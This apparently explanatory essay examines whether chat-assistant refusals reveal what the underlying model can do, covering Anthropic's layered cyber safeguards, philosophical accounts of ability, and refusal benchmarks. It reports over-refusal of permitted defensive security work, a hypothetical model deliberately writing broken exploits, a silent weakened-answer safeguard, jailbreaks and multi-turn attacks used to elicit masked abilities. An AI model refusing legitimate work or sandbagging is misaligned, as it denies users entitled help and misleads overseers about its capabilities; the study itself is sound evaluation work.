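# Do refusals in chat assistants show what the underlying model can do?

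## What answers when someone asks a chat assistant to hack

A chat assistant is a product built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to what people type and can often also act on a computer. A refusal is any response in which the assistant declines a request, whatever reason it gives. People often treat refusals as evidence of what the model can do. Suppose a person asks a consumer assistant to exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. (An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what its owner did not permit.) The assistant replies "I can't help with that", and the person concludes that the model cannot hack.

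When someone asks a chat assistant to hack, the reply depends on written instructions, the trained network, one or more screening systems and any tools available in the session. Any of these can cause a refusal.

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic has published a good deal about how it handles hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Anyone may use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against harmful use, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use. This arrangement was still in place in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

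### What the model reads first

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, every conversation begins with a system prompt, which is text that the company writes and the model reads before anything the user types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to this text do not apply to the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model. The model can therefore receive the same request with different instructions, depending on where the person sends it from.

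In the 9 June version of Fable 5's system prompt (*Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026, prompt text in English), Anthropic told the model not to write, explain or work on malicious code, even for educational purposes. The company counted vulnerability exploits as malicious code, along with ransomware and viruses. The model could tell the user that such work "isn't permitted in claude.ai even for legitimate purposes", which is a statement about the rules of one product. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic mentions cases where the model is "unable or unwilling" to help, but gives no general instruction to tell the user which applies.

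Outsiders see only part of these instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but does not publish the others. Simon Willison, a blogger who follows these prompts closely, asked Claude about a section he could not find on the public page. Claude replied that its prompt also had blocks for memory, web search, file creation and other features, depending on what was switched on in the session. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits with what Anthropic acknowledges. The instructions can also grow during a conversation. Anthropic may send the model reminders when a screening system is triggered, including one named "cyber_warning", so the model may become more cautious partway through a chat because of text the user never sees.

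### The weights

The model then processes the prompt and message using its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from the text it receives. Training sets these weights in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, which Anthropic says includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the goal of post-training was an assistant that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have.

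A model learns to refuse during post-training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of several overlapping defences. The model generates this kind of refusal word by word, like any other answer, with no outside component involved. Because the habit is in the weights, it is present wherever the model is used, including by API customers who never see Anthropic's system prompt.

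A developer can also keep a version of the model that never had this part of the training. Researchers call it a helpful-only model and use it for testing. Anthropic gave outside evaluators versions with and without what it calls harmlessness training. Mythos 5, by contrast, has the same weights as Fable 5 and so the same post-training. Anthropic removes a safeguard outside the weights for its vetted partners.

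### The classifiers

That outside safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests, answers or a model's internal activity and can block them. For hacking requests to Fable 5, Anthropic runs two in sequence. The first is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the values passing through the network as it works). Whatever the probe flags goes to the second classifier, a language model trained for this one job, and their combined judgments determine whether to block the conversation. Fable 5 has no part in the decision and may have been ready to answer, or already answering.

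A model can do a good deal of work on an exploit before anything resembling a refusal appears. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of the test, but on average only after 27 turns, where a turn is one step in the model's exchange with its tools.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for its classifiers. Ransomware, other malware and sabotage are prohibited uses. Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) and exploit development are high-risk dual use, because both defenders and attackers do them. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign use includes debugging and patching. The request from the person with the zero-day is high-risk dual use. Anthropic accepts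 that such work is routine for security professionals, but says it expects to block it on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are almost certainly harmless. Its classifiers trigger on a band of probably benign requests, which it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, conceded that some legitimate security work would trigger the safeguards too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the assistant's stored memory, so text the user didn't write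 can also trigger them.

Most people rarely encounter these blocks. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved none of the switching that follows a block. However, the boundary moves, so the same request may be refused one month and answered the next. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government put export controls on it, and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that, Anthropic admitted, flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In November the change went the other way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's own count of about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

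Other companies build their assistants in much the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with strong hacking skills, describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of misuse after the fact. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people can send Astra identical messages and get different replies.

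### The tools

An assistant's tools and network access also limit what it can do in a chat. In the Claude apps, users can switch web search and code execution on or off. A model without code execution can write a program but can't run it to test it, and a model without a network connection can't reach the target machine. If the assistant replies that it can't scan a server from this chat, it may be correctly describing the chat's limits. OpenAI includes a similar condition when it says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access".

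### What the person sees

When a classifier flags a hacking request to Fable 5, the next step depends on how the request came in. By default, the apps use a fallback, which means they pass the request to another, usually weaker, model. Here that model is Claude Opus 4.8, which scores well below Mythos 5 on Anthropic's hacking tests.

| Where the request comes from | What follows a flag | What comes back |
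|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, default setting | Opus 4.8 answers | The answer, a notice of the switch, and a label naming the model |
| Claude apps, switching turned off | The conversation pauses | A choice between editing the message and sending it to a weaker model |
| API, default setting | The answer stops or never starts | A refusal code, usually with a category such as "cyber" |
| API, fallback configured | Opus 4.8 answers | The answer, with Opus 4.8 in the field that names the model |

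The person may have chosen Fable 5 but be reading a reply from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may turn the request down a second time, in which case the refusal comes from a model the person did not choose. The app then stays on Opus 4.8 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and switching back can trigger the same block if the original request is still in the chat. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also pass requests for exploits to Opus 4.8.

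Developers can find more information in the response to a blocked request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that this response has the web's ordinary status code for success and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. The model's own refusals carry the same reason. A second field distinguishes the two by naming the classifier, but when it is empty, the program cannot tell whether the model declined or something else cut it off. The developer chooses the wording that the app then shows its users.

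With fallback configured, two models can write a single answer. If the classifier intervenes midway, the API keeps the text Fable 5 has already sent, marks where it ends, and has Opus 4.8 continue from there. Later turns of the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that statistics recorded under the name of the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. Anyone who sends hacking questions to Fable 5 through the API and records every reply as Fable 5's will make the same error when a fallback occurs.

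Users learn of the switch because Anthropic chose to tell them, and at launch it did not always do so. One safeguard, aimed at requests for help building competing language models, originally made the model less effective without notifying the user. Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made those fallbacks visible, like the ones for hacking and biology. Before that change, a user could have received a deliberately weakened answer and taken it for the model's best.

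### Two inferences

The person with the zero-day drew one conclusion from the reply. People commonly draw another from the same words.

- **"It refuses, so it cannot."** This is a claim about capability, meaning what the model would reliably achieve if someone directed it at the task under stated conditions of tools, time and attempts.
- **"It refuses, so it is safe."** This is a claim about harm. It implies that people who want help with an attack will not get it from the model, and also that the model will not carry out attacks of its own accord.

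A model's ability to write an exploit and a chat assistant's refusal to provide one don't depend on each other. A security manager might be sure that the model could write the exploit and still trust the refusal to keep it out of criminals' hands. A colleague who thinks the model is incapable of writing it would see little for the refusal to prevent.

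## Ability, willingness and permission

The security manager and the colleague disagree about what the model would have produced if it had worked on the exploit instead of declining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out a standard way philosophers handle such claims, the "conditional analysis", on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A pianist who is eating dinner can play the piano, because she would play it if she tried.

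Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts this analysis to language models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. More precisely, a model can do X if it succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This has to hold reliably across a range of test problems, under at least one set of background conditions.

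The "model" here is only the trained network. Harding and Sharadin count the system prompt, the content filters, the tools and the method of choosing each word as background conditions, which a tester may vary. An ability must be defined by a set of problems and a rule for success. "Can it hack?" has no definite answer, but "given a known flaw in V8, can it write a program that runs code of the attacker's choosing?" does. The model must also succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of printing a working exploit, but nobody would say it can write one.

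The clause about trying excludes success by coincidence. A model may repeat an exploit published before its training, succeeding on that flaw every time but failing on a new one. This is evidence of memory, not of skill at writing exploits. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case in which research showed that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect problems used to test its reasoning.

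### What "trying" means for a language model

When people try to do something, they usually intend to do it. Harding and Sharadin don't want their definition to depend on whether a language model has intentions, so they offer a behavioural test in which a tester changes the input and watches the output. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay at 57 when the tester writes "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". A model instructed "whatever I ask, output 57" also prints 57, but it isn't adding, because it still prints 57 after the numbers change.

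The same test separates a refusal from a failed attempt. If the person with the zero-day asked for an exploit for a different flaw, a real attempt would change because the new flaw needs different code, but "I can't help with that" would stay the same. That reply is directed at declining the request, which the model has done successfully.

Harding and Sharadin propose an evaluation procedure in which testers discard every output that isn't an attempt before they count successes and failures. If a model refuses all of a hundred requests, testers have nothing to count as either a success or a failure. Harding and Sharadin also warn against confident claims about a model's ability when it attempts only a narrow range of problems.

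Some definitions of capability do not mention whether the model is trying. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. It cautions against treating one failed item as a lack of capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in how the test reads the answer. The same caution applies to a single refusal. But a model that refuses every request for an exploit also behaves consistently, and a tester who scored its refusals as wrong answers could mistake the pattern for inability. Defining capability as what a model can do when it tries prevents this mistake, because a refusal then does not count as a failed attempt.

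A model that deliberately wrote slightly broken exploits would still pass the behavioural test for whether it is trying, because it would write different code for each software flaw. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always show what an output is directed at, and that testers may have to examine the computation inside the network.

### Is a refusing model like packed glass?

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. They make the same point about language models. A "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, can produce an answer to a request that the model normally declines without changing the model's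 ability.

Philosophers make a similar point about objects. A fragile glass carefully wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but many philosophers would still call it fragile. The packing "masks" the glass's disposition to break, because it stops the blow from breaking the glass but doesn't change the glass itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits the example to Johnston and Bird, and reports a reply by Choi and Gundersen that packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. This disagreement makes little practical difference for chat assistants, because both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck unwrapped.

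Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter that catches every harmful output. The product can't deliver such output, but the model inside keeps its general ability, which the filter only masks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction with a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. She has the general ability to serve but can't serve now. Similarly, Fable 5 keeps its general ability when a classifier blocks its output. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to vetted partners, has the same weights without that block.

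Trained refusals are a harder case because the habit of refusing is in the model's weights, whereas packing is outside the glass. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), mentions that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Annealing may be a better comparison than packing because it changes the glass itself. If refusal training works in the same way, a model trained to refuse to write exploits has become less able to write them.

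Choi makes a more general version of this objection. He imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and a built-in property that would destroy that microstructure as soon as anything struck it. Choi denies that this object is fragile and argues that nothing inside an object can mask its dispositions. If he is right, a refusal that comes from the weights can't mask an ability that is also in the weights. Several philosophers disagree with him, and the question remains unsettled.

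What a refusal shows about a language model's abilities depends largely on what refusal training does to the network. Harding and Sharadin discuss one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. They give several reasons to think that it leaves most abilities intact. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's output. A modest amount of further training undoes it, even when nobody intends that, and the right prompt gets around it. On this evidence, refusal training makes a model try less often but has little effect on how well it does when it tries.

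These reasons don't cover a hypothetical case that Harding and Sharadin raise, in which the training works so well that no prompt could get the model to try. We would naturally say that such a model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Theories of human ability have long faced this problem. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to do something when trying, inherit some of the older analysis's problems. To repair the analysis, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that something practically available to the model would lead to success if the model tried it. For a model that only writes text, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as doing the task.

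A trained refusal masks an ability if some prompt or setting would get a successful attempt from the same weights. If none would, the training has removed the ability. Testers can prove that such a prompt or setting exists by finding one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Comparing the same model with and without its restrictions is a more direct way to find out whether the ability remains.

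### Propensity and permission

Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given setting, as opposed to what it could do. A natural measure is a rate, such as the share of exploit requests the model attempts in one app under one system prompt. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting this rate alongside capability, since people often want to know how often a model will do something as well as whether it can. A developer can lower the rate by adding a line to the system prompt, without changing the weights.

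Permission is part of the product and consists of the company's rules about who may have what and the systems that enforce those rules. OpenAI's stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts is a difference in permission, because two people who send Astra the same message are using the same model. A person with permission can still get a refusal. Anthropic lets vetted partners use Mythos 5 for hacking work, but the model keeps its trained refusals, so it may still decline some of their requests.

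### Five cases

Suppose the task is to write a working exploit for a flaw that the model has never seen.

If a model refuses a task but would succeed if it tried, it has the capability but a low propensity to use it in that setting. The refusal doesn't reveal this, so an observer needs other evidence, such as a successful attempt by the same weights under other conditions.

A model that agrees to a task is willing, so if it fails, the failure is evidence of inability in a way that a refusal is not. One failure isn't enough, because Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under only some conditions, and a different prompt might help. Worked examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step can make it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. If the model keeps failing after testers have tried suitable prompts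 and tools, inability becomes the best explanation.

A claim about a model's capability has to state the number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies problems by a model's probability of solving them. Problems with a probability close to zero are out of reach, and those above a chosen threshold count as stable capability, which excludes lucky guesses. A success rate of 1% falls between the two on any ordinary threshold. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who can test each exploit automatically can discard the failures, so 300 attempts per flaw give him a fairly reliable source of exploits. If the target locks him out after one failed attempt, the same model is almost useless to him. Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold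 for reliability depends on the capability, and that a single success may be a concern for some harmful ones. The number of attempts still has to be realistic, because with enough of them the program that picks words at random would also succeed.

A model that succeeds at a task only with tools can do the task with those tools but not without them. This is no more a defect than a human hacker's need for a computer. But if the model picks the right exploit by name from a ready-made library, it has only shown that it can look things up. Testing it on a flaw that the library doesn't cover would show whether it can do more. Harding and Sharadin add that when the software around a model becomes especially complex, it makes sense to treat the whole combination as a new model, and the capability as belonging to that combination.

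A model that succeeds only after further training is, strictly speaking, a different model, because its weights have changed. Its success can still be evidence of what the original could do. Harding and Sharadin argue that if the model needed very little further training compared with its original training, the ability was probably there already. They suggest that the computing power needed for the further training could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

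Testers call this work elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it can reach on a task. The content of the training is a better guide to when elicitation becomes teaching than the amount of computing power, which can't mark that point exactly because tuning a model and training one differ only in degree. Training is elicitation if the model already has the knowledge it needs to succeed and the training only changes whether it attempts the task or how it presents its answers, but it becomes teaching once it supplies that knowledge.

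If testers use examples that contain no code to train a model to stop refusing, and it then writes working exploits, it must have learned to write them earlier. If the testers need thousands of worked exploits, and the model afterwards handles only flaws that resemble them, they have taught it the skill. A few dozen worked exploits could both bring out an ability the model already had and teach it something new. Testers could then check whether the model can also exploit kinds of flaw that were missing from the examples.

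### Measuring knowledge, resistance and harm separately

Benchmarks often measure only one of these things. *FUSE*, a framework that Jin, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, takes three measurements of the same models. It defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker with ordinary access get from knowledge, past the model's refusals, to usable content. This is a broader definition of "capability" than Harding and Sharadin's. If a company adds a filter, its model becomes less dangerously capable in the FUSE sense, even though the weights haven't changed.

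The main study covers chemistry and biology. Each model answered 3,773 four-option questions that tested its knowledge. Jin and colleagues converted the answers into a score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. They assume that a model with knowledge θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)), where 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A model whose knowledge equals a question's difficulty therefore has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest are mostly ordinary science that an attacker would need to know first.

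Jin and colleagues tested resistance, which they call defense, by having another AI system pressure the model over five turns in each of 298 scenarios, adapting its approach to the replies. To test harmfulness, they asked each model 200 open-ended questions. A language model then scored only the answers that complied, according to how complete and usable they were. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding outputs that aren't attempts, but it has the drawback that a model that declines the most dangerous questions is scored only on the milder ones.

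Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models: four from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from DeepSeek and one, Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. The table gives their results for seven. Resistance and harmfulness scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher resistance score means the model resisted better.

| Model | Biology correct | Chemistry correct | Resistance | Questions with no compliant answer | Harmfulness of compliant answers | Turns with an empty reply |
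|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 0.1% |
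| Kimi K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 | 2.3% |

The three measures don't reliably rise and fall together. Jin and colleagues compared how the twelve models rank on each, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and harmfulness, and 0.33 between resistance and harmfulness. All three are positive, so more knowledgeable models may tend to resist better and also to write more harmful answers when they comply. But with only twelve models, all three correlations fall short of the roughly 0.57 needed to make chance an unlikely explanation.

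Individual models show the separation more clearly. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 have almost the same average knowledge score but are 29.7 points apart on resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 shares the highest resistance score but gives the most harmful answers when it complies. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with all 200 open-ended questions, although it scored lowest of the twelve models on chemistry knowledge. The measures also changed differently over time. Resistance rose from 65.3 to 96.3 between OpenAI's earliest and latest models in the study, but only from 60.2 to 73.3 between DeepSeek's. Harmfulness did not fall in any family with more than one model.

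These scores describe products, as the column of empty replies shows. Three Claude Opus models returned nothing, not even an error message, in 68% to 79% of turns. Jin and colleagues attribute this to filtering outside the model and count empty replies as refusals. In conversations with no empty replies, the resistance of Opus 4 fell from 89.9 to 69.4, so its high score depended a good deal on the product. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed above 98, but on only 37 and 57 of the 298 scenarios, which may have been milder ones because they got past the filter. How these models would behave in the other scenarios without a filter is largely unknown.

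The scores are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. Three human experts rescored a sample and ranked the answers in a broadly similar order to the judge, but the judge's scores were on average 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness.

FUSE provides much less evidence on hacking. Jin and colleagues ran a small pilot with DeepSeek V3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had tools and an isolated network to attack. All three answered at least 98.7% of 75 multiple-choice questions correctly, while their resistance scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2 across 16 attack scenarios. Here too, resistance varied among models with similar scores for knowledge, but the questions were too easy to reveal differences in what the models knew. A model can also pick the right statement about an exploit from four options without being able to write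 the exploit.

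## What triggers a refusal, and what "I can't" means

A refusal often doesn't show whether a model lacks ability, willingness or permission. Suppose the person with the zero-day reads "I can't write an exploit for this flaw". The model may never have learned to write exploits. It may know how but need the program's source code, which the person didn't paste in. The company's system prompt may rule out exploits, or the model may have learned in post-training to decline requests that look harmful. "Can't" is normal English in all four cases. For example, a pharmacist may say she "can't" sell a drug without a prescription even though she has it in stock.

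### "Cannot" and "should not"

Many early lists of refusals covered only requests that a model ought to turn down. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme of 16 categories that also covers requests a model is unable to fulfil. The "should not" group includes requests that break the law, invade someone's privacy, spread dangerous information or go against the system prompt. The "cannot" group includes requests for a type of output the model doesn't produce (such as a picture from a text-only model), requests beyond its skill, requests that make no sense, and requests for which it lacks information. The missing information may be an event after the model's training, a fact nobody knows, or a file the user forgot to attach.

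When an assistant cannot do a task, only a lack of skill or knowledge is a limitation of the trained network. If the problem is a file missing from the conversation, the user can fix it by attaching the file.

The two groups also overlap. If someone asks a text-only model for a gory picture, the model could decline because the content is gory or because it can't make pictures. A refusal on ethical grounds therefore doesn't prove that the model could have done the task. A weak model may decline to write an exploit because exploits are harmful, but also lack the ability to write one.

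People find it hard to tell from a reply which reason applies. Four annotators working for von Recum and colleagues independently labelled 501 refusals from public training datasets. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and for 10.2% they chose four or more different categories between them. Many of the replies gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess one from the request. The sample was deliberately weighted towards unusual refusals, and ordinary ones are probably easier to sort. But even specialists' wording can be ambiguous. *Cannot or Should Not?* defines a legal refusal using the phrase "not being able to" for a model that doesn't carry out the instruction.

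A newer scheme classifies refusals by their stated reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and the models refused 77% of them. The table lists the reasons, with examples from the annotators' guide. The last column applies the older distinction.

| Reason in the reply | Example | Share of refusals | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
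| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% | Unclear |
| Lack of ability, access or information | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | 1% | Cannot |
| Rules or guidelines | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% | Should not |
| Harm or wrongdoing | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% | Should not |

"I can't help with that" counts as giving no reason, and so does "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request", because being an AI doesn't explain why the model declined. On this reading, the person with the zero-day learned nothing about the model's skill from "I can't" alone.

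The 1% figure applies only to harmful requests. Li and colleagues didn't include ordinary requests that were too hard, where claims of inability are presumably more common. The labels are fairly reliable. GPT-5.5 assigned them, and they matched human annotators' labels on the reason for 72 of 77 refusals.

The stated reason can also change while the weights stay the same. Qwen3-32B, an open model, can either answer directly or reason at length first. With reasoning switched on, the share of its refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. Stated reasons also differ between models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4o lacked the ability more often, because the stated reason is also generated text and may or may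 not match what caused the refusal.

### How models learn to refuse

Models learn most of their refusals in post-training. In one common step, developers collect example requests and answers, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make each answer more likely. In another step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the model for declining harmful requests. For these requests, the training doesn't depend on whether the model could have done the task, so a model that could write a working exploit and a model that would produce nonsense can both learn to say "I can't help with that".

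Developers also train models to admit ignorance, so that they invent fewer facts. This requires some idea of what the particular model knows, which training data borrowed from elsewhere may not provide. More than half of the 8,650 refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real conversations between people and chatbots. A new model trained on such conversations could copy an older chatbot's claims about its own limits. If the older one truthfully said that it couldn't browse the web, the new one might say the same even when it has a browser.

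Safety training can also make a model decline general-knowledge questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, further trained three small open models on safety examples alone, and all three then declined more questions from a standard trivia test than before. Llama 3 8B declined 32% of the questions, up from 17%. Its correct answers fell from 63% to 49%, while its wrong answers stayed at about 19% to 20%, so the new refusals mostly replaced correct answers.

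Some of this change may be a real loss of ability, because the model's score on a separate multiple-choice knowledge test also fell by about five and a half points. That qualifies Harding and Sharadin's view that refusal training leaves most abilities intact. But much of the change is probably the model declining more readily, and a user who saw only the new refusals would underestimate what it could answer.

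Models can refuse even before post-training. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three small models that had only been pre-trained (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the models refused 48% of the instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. The researchers presented each instruction as a message from a user to an assistant, and a pre-trained model continues the text it receives. An assistant in such a text would often decline, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction of what comes next.

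However, the models may have copied earlier chatbots. ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web by the time developers gathered the training data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. LLaMA 1, whose training data is older than ChatGPT, still refused about half of the instructions, which suggests that chatbot text isn't the whole explanation. Unlike the other models, though, LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals and often answered that it didn't understand or didn't know how.

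One of the researchers' guesses is that people very often write "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how to" online. If so, a model can claim it is unable to do something because such claims often follow such requests, whether or not it is able to. LLaMA 1 was also weak enough to answer some instructions by repeating them, so some of its claims of inability may have been true by accident.

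### What the two kinds have in common inside a model

Son and colleagues studied whether a model arrives at a refusal in the same way when it lacks the requested information as when it shouldn't give it. To compare the two cases fairly, they wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. The prompts in one set might ask how to find a target's phone number. One prompt names a target that doesn't exist, so the model can't have the answer. Another names a real and sensitive target, so the model shouldn't give the answer. The other two are controls, which use almost the same wording but name targets that the model can properly answer about.

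They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. Son and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model would reply. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the control prompt's activations from the refused prompt's and averaged the differences over all 213 sets. This average is a direction that describes how the activations shift when the model is about to refuse.

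They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the cosine was highest, it was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Each direction therefore has a large part in common with the other and a smaller part of its own. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, the common part has length √((1 + *c*)/2) and the separate part has length √((1 − *c*)/2). For a cosine of 0.75, these lengths are 0.94 and 0.35.

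Son and colleagues found that the overlap is uneven. They trained a simple classifier on activations to distinguish safety refusals from their controls, and it classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The internal signs of a safety refusal seem closer to a general signal for declining, while the signs of missing knowledge are more specific.

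The two kinds of refusal differ most clearly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues identified which words the directions in those layers make more or less likely. In the Llama version with extra training, the part the two directions share favours "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separates words such as "presently", on the knowledge side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side. They call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers add the reason.

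They also tested the directions by adding them to the activations while the models read harmless control prompts. Refusals generally became more common, sharply in the Llama version with extra training but only slightly in the Gemma one. In a worked example, adding the knowledge-specific part produced a reply about missing information, and adding the safety-specific part produced one about safety. These interventions are better evidence than the cosines because they changed what the models did. The evidence about stated reasons is weaker because it rests on examples.

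"Commit-then-specify" may be too neat a description, because the lopsided overlap is visible from the early layers, so the two kinds of refusal are partly distinct well before the final ones. The matched prompts are also all clear cases, and the models are small. The most important limitation for hacking is that every "cannot" prompt concerns something that doesn't exist or that nobody could verify. None asks for a task that is real but too difficult, so the study doesn't show what happens inside a model that declines to write an exploit it would have failed to write. Its results do suggest that the two kinds of refusal may sound so alike because they share much of the same internal signal, which also produces apologetic wording.

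### What sets off a refusal to a defender

Requests from people who defend computer systems are a good test of what triggers refusals, because defenders have legitimate aims but discuss the same things as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The students had permission to make every request.

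The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates also varied with what the students wrote:

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| About hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
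| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

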